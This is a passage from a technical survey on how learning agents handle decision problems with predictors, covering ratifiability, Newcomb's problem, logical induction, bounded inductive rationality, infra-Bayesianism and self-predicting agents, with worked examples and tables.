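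The main theorem is that if such an agent's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy selects has the highest expected reward given that policy. The theorem assumes that in the limit the agent almost always takes the act it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Common update rules meet the second condition if the agent keeps trying every act, its learning rates are suitable, and rewards vary continuously with the policy. The idea of the proof is that if some other act were better under the limiting policy, the agent would eventually learn this and move away from that policy.

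In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so the agent's policy can't converge to one-boxing. In other problems, the theorem allows several limits. Suppose an agent plays a game against someone who independently draws moves from the same policy, and each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Three policies are ratifiable, but the only good one is always choosing A, which earns 2. Always choosing B earns 1, and choosing A with probability 1/3 earns only 2/3 on average.

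If the agent stops exploring, it can converge to a wider range of policies. The acts it still takes must look equally good, but acts it has abandoned may be better. Every policy that always takes the same act meets this weaker condition, including one-boxing, so an agent might keep one-boxing because it stopped trying two-boxing early enough.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts. An agent that did this in the problem above would learn that its average reward rises with p. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say it remains to be seen whether it is practical. The agent would have to keep each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies. It takes one box when the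 predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, but they told it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

### Learning that never settles

In the repeated version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death chooses a city with the same probabilities as the man. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability q, then Aleppo is worth 10 × (1 − q), Damascus is worth 10q, and his average is 20q(1 − q). His highest possible average is 5, which he gets by choosing each city half the time. This is also the only ratifiable policy.

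An epsilon-greedy man can't settle on that policy, because he always has a favourite city. Suppose he explores by visiting the other city 10% of the time. While he favours Aleppo, his average reward is 1 there and 9 in Damascus, so he eventually switches. The rewards then reverse, and he eventually switches back. Over the years his visits may divide evenly between the cities, but Death responds to his current policy, not his lifetime record. His average reward is therefore 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8, and it would be even lower if he explored less.

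A softmax agent can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a lopsided version where being caught in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, is also the best and pays about 6.7 on average. After n rounds, the temperature was n^(−α), so a larger α made the agent stop experimenting sooner. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each α they tried. The agent reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and a plot of its success rate against α had a distinct kink at α = 0.5.

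Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but that an agent may not learn it. Their Repellor Problem has three acts, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/3. Near that policy, an act becomes more valuable the more the agent uses it, so an agent that slightly favours one act learns to favour it more and moves away from the equilibrium. They prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax agents whose temperature falls slowly, almost surely never converge to this policy.

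Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, the same of a more familiar game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses with the agent's own probabilities. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with an epsilon-greedy agent that explored 1% of the time, the agent kept changing its favourite throw, at longer and longer intervals. Softmax agents also failed to settle.

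Convergence wouldn't help much in this game, because the only ratifiable policy is also the worst one. That policy is to make each throw a third of the time, and it averages −3, whereas an agent that always played rock would draw every round and get 0. Wins and losses are equally common under every policy, and a loss subtracts more than a win adds, so an agent does worst when it draws least often, which happens when it mixes evenly.

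### What can settle when the policy doesn't

Even if the policy keeps changing, the proportion of rounds in which the agent takes each act may converge. Bell and colleagues prove several conditions on these proportions for problems with a single situation, when the agent has one favourite act at a time and explores less and less. The acts whose proportions do not shrink to zero must all be equally good when each is the act the agent always performs. If there are two or more such acts, then while the agent is nearly always performing one of them, some other act must look at least as good, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to switch.

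The two cities in Death in Damascus meet both conditions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always one-boxes gets a reward of 10 and an agent that always two-boxes gets 5, so an agent can't divide its time between the two choices in fixed positive proportions. The theorems don't imply that it must end up taking both boxes nearly all the time.

Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent explores 10% of the time and estimates each act's value by its average reward over the agent's whole history. While the agent favours one box, its occasional two-boxing yields 14, which raises the average for two-boxing until the agent switches. Two-boxing then yields only 6, and the agent does it in most rounds, so its average soon falls and the agent switches back. This switching continues, with the agent favouring one box in about 83% of rounds and both averages at about 8.8. An agent that starts by two-boxing for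 a long time can instead get stuck two-boxing, with an average reward of 5.5 per round.

So a learner can one-box most of the time even though its policy can't converge to one-boxing. It does well because its estimates lag behind changes in its policy. Its early history determines which of the two patterns it falls into.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

The learners described so far only keep track of rewards. An agent that reasons about a predictor's code, or bets on a distant digit of π, also needs credences about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be as sure of every theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

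*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Traders are efficient programs that place orders each day based on the price history, while another process slowly publishes proofs. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For instance, if the market kept pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

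Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can generate such prices, although very slowly. The credences converge to a logically consistent set, and they often reflect a pattern long before proofs are available. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the credence that a distant digit is 7 approaches 10%.

The method can also handle statements about its own prices, such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". If every trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. The definition of a trader prevents this by requiring orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

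The algorithm's beliefs become good in the limit, but that isn't enough for good decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical and say that it doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) cites a later argument by Garrabrant that simply maximizing expected utility with the algorithm's credences fails, because the agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take.

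Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 and a $10 note, and a rich trader bets that the payoff will be zero if the agent takes the $10 note. The bet is void if the agent takes the $5 note. The agent consults the market's conditional credences and takes the $5 note, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. Both the credences and the acts can settle this way, with the agent taking the smaller note forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a related problem, in which a self-predicting agent keeps missing a larger reward because its model of its own behaviour is pessimistic.

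### The problem with exploring

If the agent sometimes took the $10 note regardless of its estimates, the trader would lose money, and the agent would learn that the larger note is better. But forced exploration means performing some bad acts on purpose, and one of them could be disastrous.

Exploration also changes what the agent learns about a predictor. Suppose the agent takes either a $5 or a $10 note and also receives $100 times the probability that a forecaster gave to its taking the $5 note. An agent that always takes $5 can expect about $105 a round, and one that always takes $10 about $10. But if the forecaster can't tell which rounds the agent will use for exploration, taking the $10 note always looks $5 better, just as two-boxing looks better under EDT when a die unpredictably overrides the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 note and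 loses nearly all of the bonus.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't expect it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1. If the opponent could foresee the exploratory defections and match them, the agent would learn to cooperate.

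Researchers who study learning from trial and error often aim to minimize regret, the difference between what the agent gets and what the best available act would have given it. In a version of Newcomb's problem discussed by Oesterheld and colleagues, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box, and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while an agent that always takes both gets 0.25 and has no regret. Minimizing regret would therefore lead the agent to take both boxes and get the lower reward, because doing so also lowers the value of one-boxing. For this reason, their theory compares an agent's rewards with promises about what it would receive, and doesn't use the rewards for acts it didn't take.

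### Hypotheses that make promises

A "boundedly rational inductive agent" faces an endless sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates that option's reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, usually all the programs that run within some time limit. In every round, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

An agent has to meet two requirements to count as rational:

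- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against that hypothesis. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and total rewards in those tests must fall further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

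The promises matter because hypotheses may face tests of different difficulty. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives whichever number it picks. One hypothesis recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first only when every number is below 1/2, and the second only when some are above, the second will have the higher average reward even though it is the worse hypothesis. The agent can instead check whether it received what each hypothesis promised in the round when it was tested.

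Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build an agent that meets both requirements by running an auction before each decision:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its current wealth.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses its bid as the estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n.

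The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimation disappears in the limit. But each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so one that has lost all its wealth can eventually build up enough for another test.

To see the auction at work, consider their simplified version of the Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option would pay 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one, and pays 0 if it chooses the risky one. Hypothesis 1 recommends the safe option and promises 0.5, and hypothesis 2 recommends the risky option and promises 1. If both start with no wealth and the first tie goes to hypothesis 1, the auction proceeds as follows:

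| Round | Bid for the safe option | Bid for the risky option | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.5 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 6 to 33 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 0.50 (slightly higher) | 0 |
| 35 to 248 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 249 | 0.5 | 0.50 (slightly higher) | 0 |

Each test of the risky option uses up that hypothesis's wealth, and the next test comes at a round number about seven times as large. The agent's average reward approaches 0.5, and the share of rounds in which it takes the safe option approaches 100%. Under CDT, the agent would never settle on the safe option, because that option isn't ratifiable.

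The agent must use slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If it could run within the same limit, one hypothesis could always recommend an option the agent was about to reject and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would fail the coverage requirement.

### What the agent is guaranteed to get

Suppose that in every round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a known amount when the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward will then eventually be at least the average of those amounts. For example, an agent that faces the Adversarial Offer repeatedly can always decline to buy, so in the long run it won't lose money on average. If Newcomb's predictor is always right, taking one box always yields the million, so the agent learns to take one box. These results are good if choices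 are judged by the money received, though two-boxers reject that standard.

A similar result covers options with unpredictable rewards. Suppose that in round t, the agent can take a fixed reward or a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of π in position 2^t is 1, and 0 otherwise. As long as the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the fixed reward is below 0.5 and to take the fixed reward when it is above 0.5. The result also applies to repeated Dicing with Death. If Death can foresee everything except the coin, the toss is worth 5 minus the fee, so the agent will average at least that much. Without the coin, the result guarantees nothing useful, since the agent dies in whichever city it chooses.

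Both results depend on how the predictor responds to tests. If Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's program, it foresees even a rare test of one-boxing and fills the opaque box. But if it predicts from the agent's long-run habits, an agent that usually takes both boxes will find the opaque box empty whenever it tests one-boxing. The hypothesis that one-boxing yields a million will then fail every test, so the agent can keep taking both boxes and still meet both requirements.

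### Games between learning agents

When two of these agents play each other, each is guaranteed at least as much as it could secure by always making the same move. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, always defecting guarantees 1. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts can emerge in the long run between some pair of agents that meet the requirements. The proportion of rounds with each pair of moves converges to a value as close as one likes to the proportion in that pattern.

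So the criterion allows the agents to learn to cooperate and get 2 each. It also allows them to settle on an unequal pattern in which one averages 2.4 and the other 1.2, or on defecting nearly all the time.

The proof shows how cooperation can survive. Suppose both agents cooperate in nearly all rounds and estimate a reward of 1.5. They reserve a few rounds for tests, and whenever one agent tests its hypotheses, the other defects. An agent testing the hypothesis "defect, and get 3" therefore gets only 1. Defecting in an ordinary round would have yielded 3, but neither agent tries it. Even the accurate hypothesis "cooperate, and get 2" fails, because the agent tests it only when the other is defecting. The tests must continue forever to meet the coverage requirement, but they don't have to be representative. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the proportions of moves converge to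 the equilibria of standard game theory.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses an earlier result in which learning players never reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The players' rewards include tiny random disturbances. In a game like matching pennies, rational players randomize only if their options have exactly equal value, and the disturbances almost always break the tie, so the players fail to predict each other. The paper's own convergence result avoids this failure by using a countable set of policies, each with a positive initial probability.

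### Decisions that happen once

All these guarantees concern averages over an endless sequence, so they don't determine what an agent should do the first time it meets a predictor. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't determine the odds at which someone should bet on a particular unproved conjecture today. An agent that is rational in their sense could also choose badly for the first million rounds, since no finite number of mistakes affects the long-run average.

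Their agent doesn't need random exploration, but it still has to test tempting hypotheses repeatedly. In the theory, a bad test yields at worst a reward of 0 for one round. The man in Damascus would die if a test went wrong, so he would have no later rounds. The agent also aims only for the best reward in the current round, ignoring how its choice affects later decisions. It therefore has no reason to pay now for a contract that would make a later predictor expect one-boxing, even if the contract would earn back many times its price.

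## Can an agent do better by planning for the worst case or by predicting itself?

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and shifts probability towards those that predict well. The usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list. An agent surrounded by predictors can hardly meet that condition. Its world contains the agent itself, and often other agents at least as complex, so describing it completely would take more computation than the agent has.

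Researchers have tried two opposite remedies. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world and plans for the worst case consistent with them. Embedded universal prediction keeps the hypotheses complete and includes the agent in them, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Suppose an agent watches a string of binary digits that is too complicated to predict, except that every second digit is 0. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for the other digits too, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0. The agent can learn this pattern and use it without assigning probabilities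 to the rest.

To value a plan with payoff f, the agent uses the lowest expected value that any distribution in its set Ψ gives:

E_Ψ(f) = min E_μ(f), over the distributions μ in Ψ

It then chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

For example, suppose a machine shows either red or blue, and the agent knows only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. A ticket pays $1 if its colour comes up.

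| | Value with a uniform prior | Infra-Bayesian value |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on red | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Ticket on blue | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| A fair coin picks the ticket's colour | $0.50 | $0.50 |

With the coin, the ticket wins half the time whatever the chance of red is. The infra-Bayesian agent would therefore pay up to 20 cents to let the coin decide. An agent with a single probability for red would never pay for the coin, because one of the two tickets is always worth at least 50 cents to it. A follower of CDT refuses the merchant's coin toss in Dicing with Death for the same reason.

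### Keeping to a plan after an observation

Sets of distributions make it harder to learn from observations. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, an agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

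Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. Given that, the agent's plan for heads has these average results:

| If the coin lands heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" either way. But suppose the agent waits until it sees heads and then considers only what it can still win. Each answer wins 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent and may abandon its plan.

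To avoid this, the agent records what it would have won if the coin had landed tails. It replaces each member of its set with a weighted distribution λμ and a constant b, and values a plan at λ × E_μ(f) + b. Whenever an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's expected payoff to b. Here b is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads, which restores the figures in the table. The agent can therefore update step by step and still follow the policy it would have chosen in advance, as UDT recommends. If its set has only one member, b is the same for every option, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

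### How the agent comes to take one box

Planning for the worst case doesn't by itself lead to one-boxing, because taking both boxes also has the better worst case. Kosoy and Appel therefore let Murphy choose among several environments, one for each prediction the predictor might have made. They also give the agent an enormous or infinite reward, called Nirvana, if it proves the prediction wrong. Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, so he never chooses one whose prediction the agent would falsify.

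*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, has a tidier version. The agent tries to minimize its worst-case loss, which is 0 if it gets $1,000,000 and 1 if it gets $1,000. If its act contradicts a perfect prediction, the probability of that branch disappears, so the branch adds no loss.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst-case loss |
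|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0 | Contradiction, 0 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | Contradiction, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box because the encoding rules out false predictions, an assumption that won't persuade a two-boxer. The encoding avoids logical counterfactuals only because the designer specifies what follows from each predicted policy.

With the same encoding, the agent refuses to pay in a version of Evidential Blackmail where the demand is $1,000 and there is a 1% chance of $1 million in termite damage. Its worst-case average loss is $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays. FDT recommends all three choices, whereas CDT and EDT each recommend only one. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to FDT that a learning agent could run as code.

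### Predictions about acts the agent never takes

The approximation fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, when a perfect predictor supplies the million only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Even if the agent would do so, Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor expected it to take both boxes. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees the million and never contradicts the prediction. Its worst case is an empty box whatever it would do with a full one, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing.

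*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses the term "pseudocausality" for the condition that fails here. It requires that anyone who follows a worse policy has some chance of reaching a situation where the best policy would act differently. Newcomb's original problem meets this condition, because a two-boxer faces the choice and takes both boxes. Counterfactual mugging meets it too, because an agent that would refuse still gets the demand half the time. But with a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, people who would take both never see the million, so they never reach the situation where the best policy would take only one box.

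A little noise fixes this if the problem repeats. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. Eventually the agent sees the million, takes one box and contradicts the prediction. The chance that a false prediction goes uncontradicted for 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or less than 1%, so over many rounds Murphy has to predict correctly most of the time. In a single round the noise doesn't help, and the agent remains indifferent.

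### What the regret bounds guarantee

*Formalizing Newcombian problems* proves that when pseudocausality holds, a policy that is optimal in the long run for the encoded problem is also optimal for the original one. If the encoding is among a learner's hypotheses, the learner can have low regret in Newcomb's problem only by converging to one-boxing. The value-based learners discussed earlier can't converge to that policy.

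Regret here is the gap between what the agent gets and the most that a true hypothesis guarantees. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, where no choice affects later rounds. In many natural cases, total regret after N rounds grows no faster than √N times factors that depend on the problem's dimension. If regret grows at that rate, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total and halves the average per round. In one special case with dimension D, the bound is D²√N, ignoring logarithms, although earlier work shows that D√N is possible.

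None of the agent's hypotheses has to describe the environment completely, but at least one must be correct about the parts it describes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) adds that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis will earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. An agent that plans for the worst case can therefore still benefit from a favourable environment if one of its hypotheses describes what makes it favourable.

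*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* does not settle when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently. It also leaves problems where acts have lasting effects to later work, though Gelb's series covers known bounds for some of them.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues described the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which they built for small problems without lasting effects. The agent stores only the corner points of each set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. As a check, they gave it a set with a single member, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments.

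They then let the agent choose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that the two probabilities were at particular ends of their ranges. Some of these agents pulled arm 1. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can earn up to 0.5 less per round, on average, than the better arm would pay, while the infra-Bayesian agent can earn at most 0.3 less.

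That is a weak baseline, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The infra-Bayesian agent also sticks with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards. If the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, it loses an average of 0.3 per round forever compared with pulling arm 1. This doesn't contradict the √N bounds, because the agent has no regret relative to its guarantee of 0.4.

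In a harder test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a credence of either 99% or 1% that they are in one. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about the world.

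| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a credence of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a credence of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a credence of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the well-informed Bayesian agent and far better than the misinformed one. The misinformed agent hardly improved when it explored by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, and its median regret was then 595.2. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it avoids the arm that gives more reward even after learning which one that is.

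This is the main practical objection to worst-case planning, and the choice of hypotheses doesn't remove it. Aryal and colleagues had the agent average over which arm is better but plan for the worst case about whether the world is risky. If it had averaged over both, it would have needed a prior for risk. So the designer still judges how seriously to take each danger when deciding what goes into the set.

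Their Newcomb test, which left the agent nothing to learn, doesn't test worst-case planning either, because the agent has a single exact model of the predictor and so its worst-case expected value is the same as its ordinary expected value. With $1 and $10 in the boxes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the policy of one-boxing is worth $9 and that of two-boxing $2, so any agent that compares policies will take one box.

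### An agent that predicts its own acts

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a hypothesis is a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's acts as well as its observations. The agent averages over universes:

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) × λ(h), summing over the universes λ

Here h is a history of alternating acts and observations, and w(λ) is the initial weight of universe λ. The average contains a self-model, ρ(act | history), which predicts what the agent will do next, and an environment model, ρ(observation | history, act), which predicts what it will then see. AIXI updates its beliefs only on what it observes, but this agent also updates on its own acts. If it cooperates, universes in which agents like it cooperate gain weight.

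An "embedded best response" is a policy that maximizes expected future reward according to the environment model. This is the action-evidential rule that Everitt and colleagues defined, so the agent shares EDT's weaknesses. For example, it would pay in Evidential Blackmail once the message arrived.

The definition requires every possible history to have a positive probability, because otherwise the environment model would be undefined for some acts. The paper calls this a "grain of uncertainty", and including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to satisfy it. The convergence theorem also requires a "grain of truth", which holds if the true universe, with the agent in it, has positive weight. The agent's predictions of its own acts and everything else then become accurate in the limit.

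### Two copies that don't know they are copies

The paper applies this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other has the same policy as itself, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Because the agents are copies, they always act alike.

Let c be the agent's current credence that it faces a copy, and q the chance that an independent opponent would cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2c + 2q(1 − c) and defecting is worth c + (1 + 2q)(1 − c). The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

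Each matching move raises that credence. Let m be the prior probability that an independent opponent would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, c = α / (α + (1 − α) × m). If α is 0.1 and m halves each round, the credence rises like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
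| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 |

The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. But if the prior gives a weight of 0.25 to policies that always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.25, c never rises above 0.31, and the two copies defect forever. They have seen the same evidence as the agents that learned to cooperate and differ only in their priors.

The paper defends a high α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as much code to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short programs gives more weight to the universe with identical agents. The paper also proves that such a prior always creates some link between the agent's policy and its surroundings. But description length depends on the programming language, and the argument doesn't ensure that α will be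 high enough in a particular game.

An agent that doesn't treat its acts as evidence could also learn to cooperate here if it assigned a high enough prior to the hypothesis that its move causes the other player to copy it. That hypothesis is false, and according to the paper, such a prior is harder to justify.

### Equilibria that depend on beliefs

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the Nash equilibrium with a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

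Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can meet both conditions. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself. Cooperating is then the best response, and both cooperate, so neither sees anything that contradicts its belief. Mutual defection also meets both conditions.

The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games, if they know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. When agents also have to learn their rewards and may not see what others do, the concept excludes almost nothing, because any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For instance, an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic never changes, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Subjective versions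 of Nash equilibrium have the same defect.

Accurate prediction therefore doesn't ensure good choices. The agent has some incentive to explore, since information can improve its later rewards, but according to the paper this incentive is often too weak to overcome a belief that exploring would be catastrophic. The paper leaves stronger forms of exploration for future work.

### Reflective oracles

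The grain of truth is hard to provide. Suppose two agents each plan using a list of the other's possible policies. The first agent's planning produces a new policy that may not be on the second agent's list. Adding it to that list changes the second agent's plan, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that breaks this circle. It answers questions such as "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 0.5?", and the program may consult the same oracle. A program could therefore query the oracle about itself and do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the contrary program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 0.5 and neither answer is wrong.

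Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. An agent with one can consider universes that contain other agents like itself, so its hypotheses can include the true one. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. This means a program can keep revising each answer until it is right, but there may never be a way to tell that the answer is final.

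If a program runs forever without giving an output, a reflective oracle may treat it as having output 0 or 1, in any proportion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative without this arbitrariness, the "reflective universal inductor", which answers questions about the average prediction of all programs that can consult it. Reflective oracles let agents have different priors and plan over an unlimited future, but agents that use the inductor must all have the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per act, which rules out unlimited planning.

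### How the two approaches compare

| | Infra-Bayesian agent | Self-predicting agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the hypotheses must include | A true partial description | The complete universe, with the agent in it |
| What researchers have proved | Average reward approaches the best guarantee, if pseudocausality holds in problems with predictors | Predictions become accurate, and play in repeated games approaches an equilibrium, which may be a poor one |
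| Computability | Runs on small problems | The ideal version needs an oracle that no program can fully replace |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuses to pay | Pays |

Both approaches give stable advice in Death in Damascus. For an infra-Bayesian agent that treats a false prediction as impossible, the worst case in either city is death, so it stays in Damascus if the ride to Aleppo is unpleasant. The self-predicting agent also stays, as EDT recommends, once it knows how accurate Death's predictions are.

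Either agent would also use a coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies and treat a random number generator as part of the environment, so their theory can also represent a man who has no such coin. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent plays optimally in a lopsided version of the problem, but give no figures.

The two agents can disagree when they don't know how well Death predicts. Suppose survival is worth 10, and Death either predicts perfectly or only guesses. Choosing a city is then worth 0 if Death predicts perfectly and 5 if Death guesses, while tossing a coin that Death can't foresee is worth 5 either way. An infra-Bayesian agent that assigns no probabilities to the two cases will pay up to 5 for the toss, so it can pay almost 5 for nothing if Death is only guessing. A self-predicting agent that gives perfect prediction a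 credence of 1% will pay at most 0.05. If the merchant charges more, this agent will refuse the toss and die if Death predicts perfectly.
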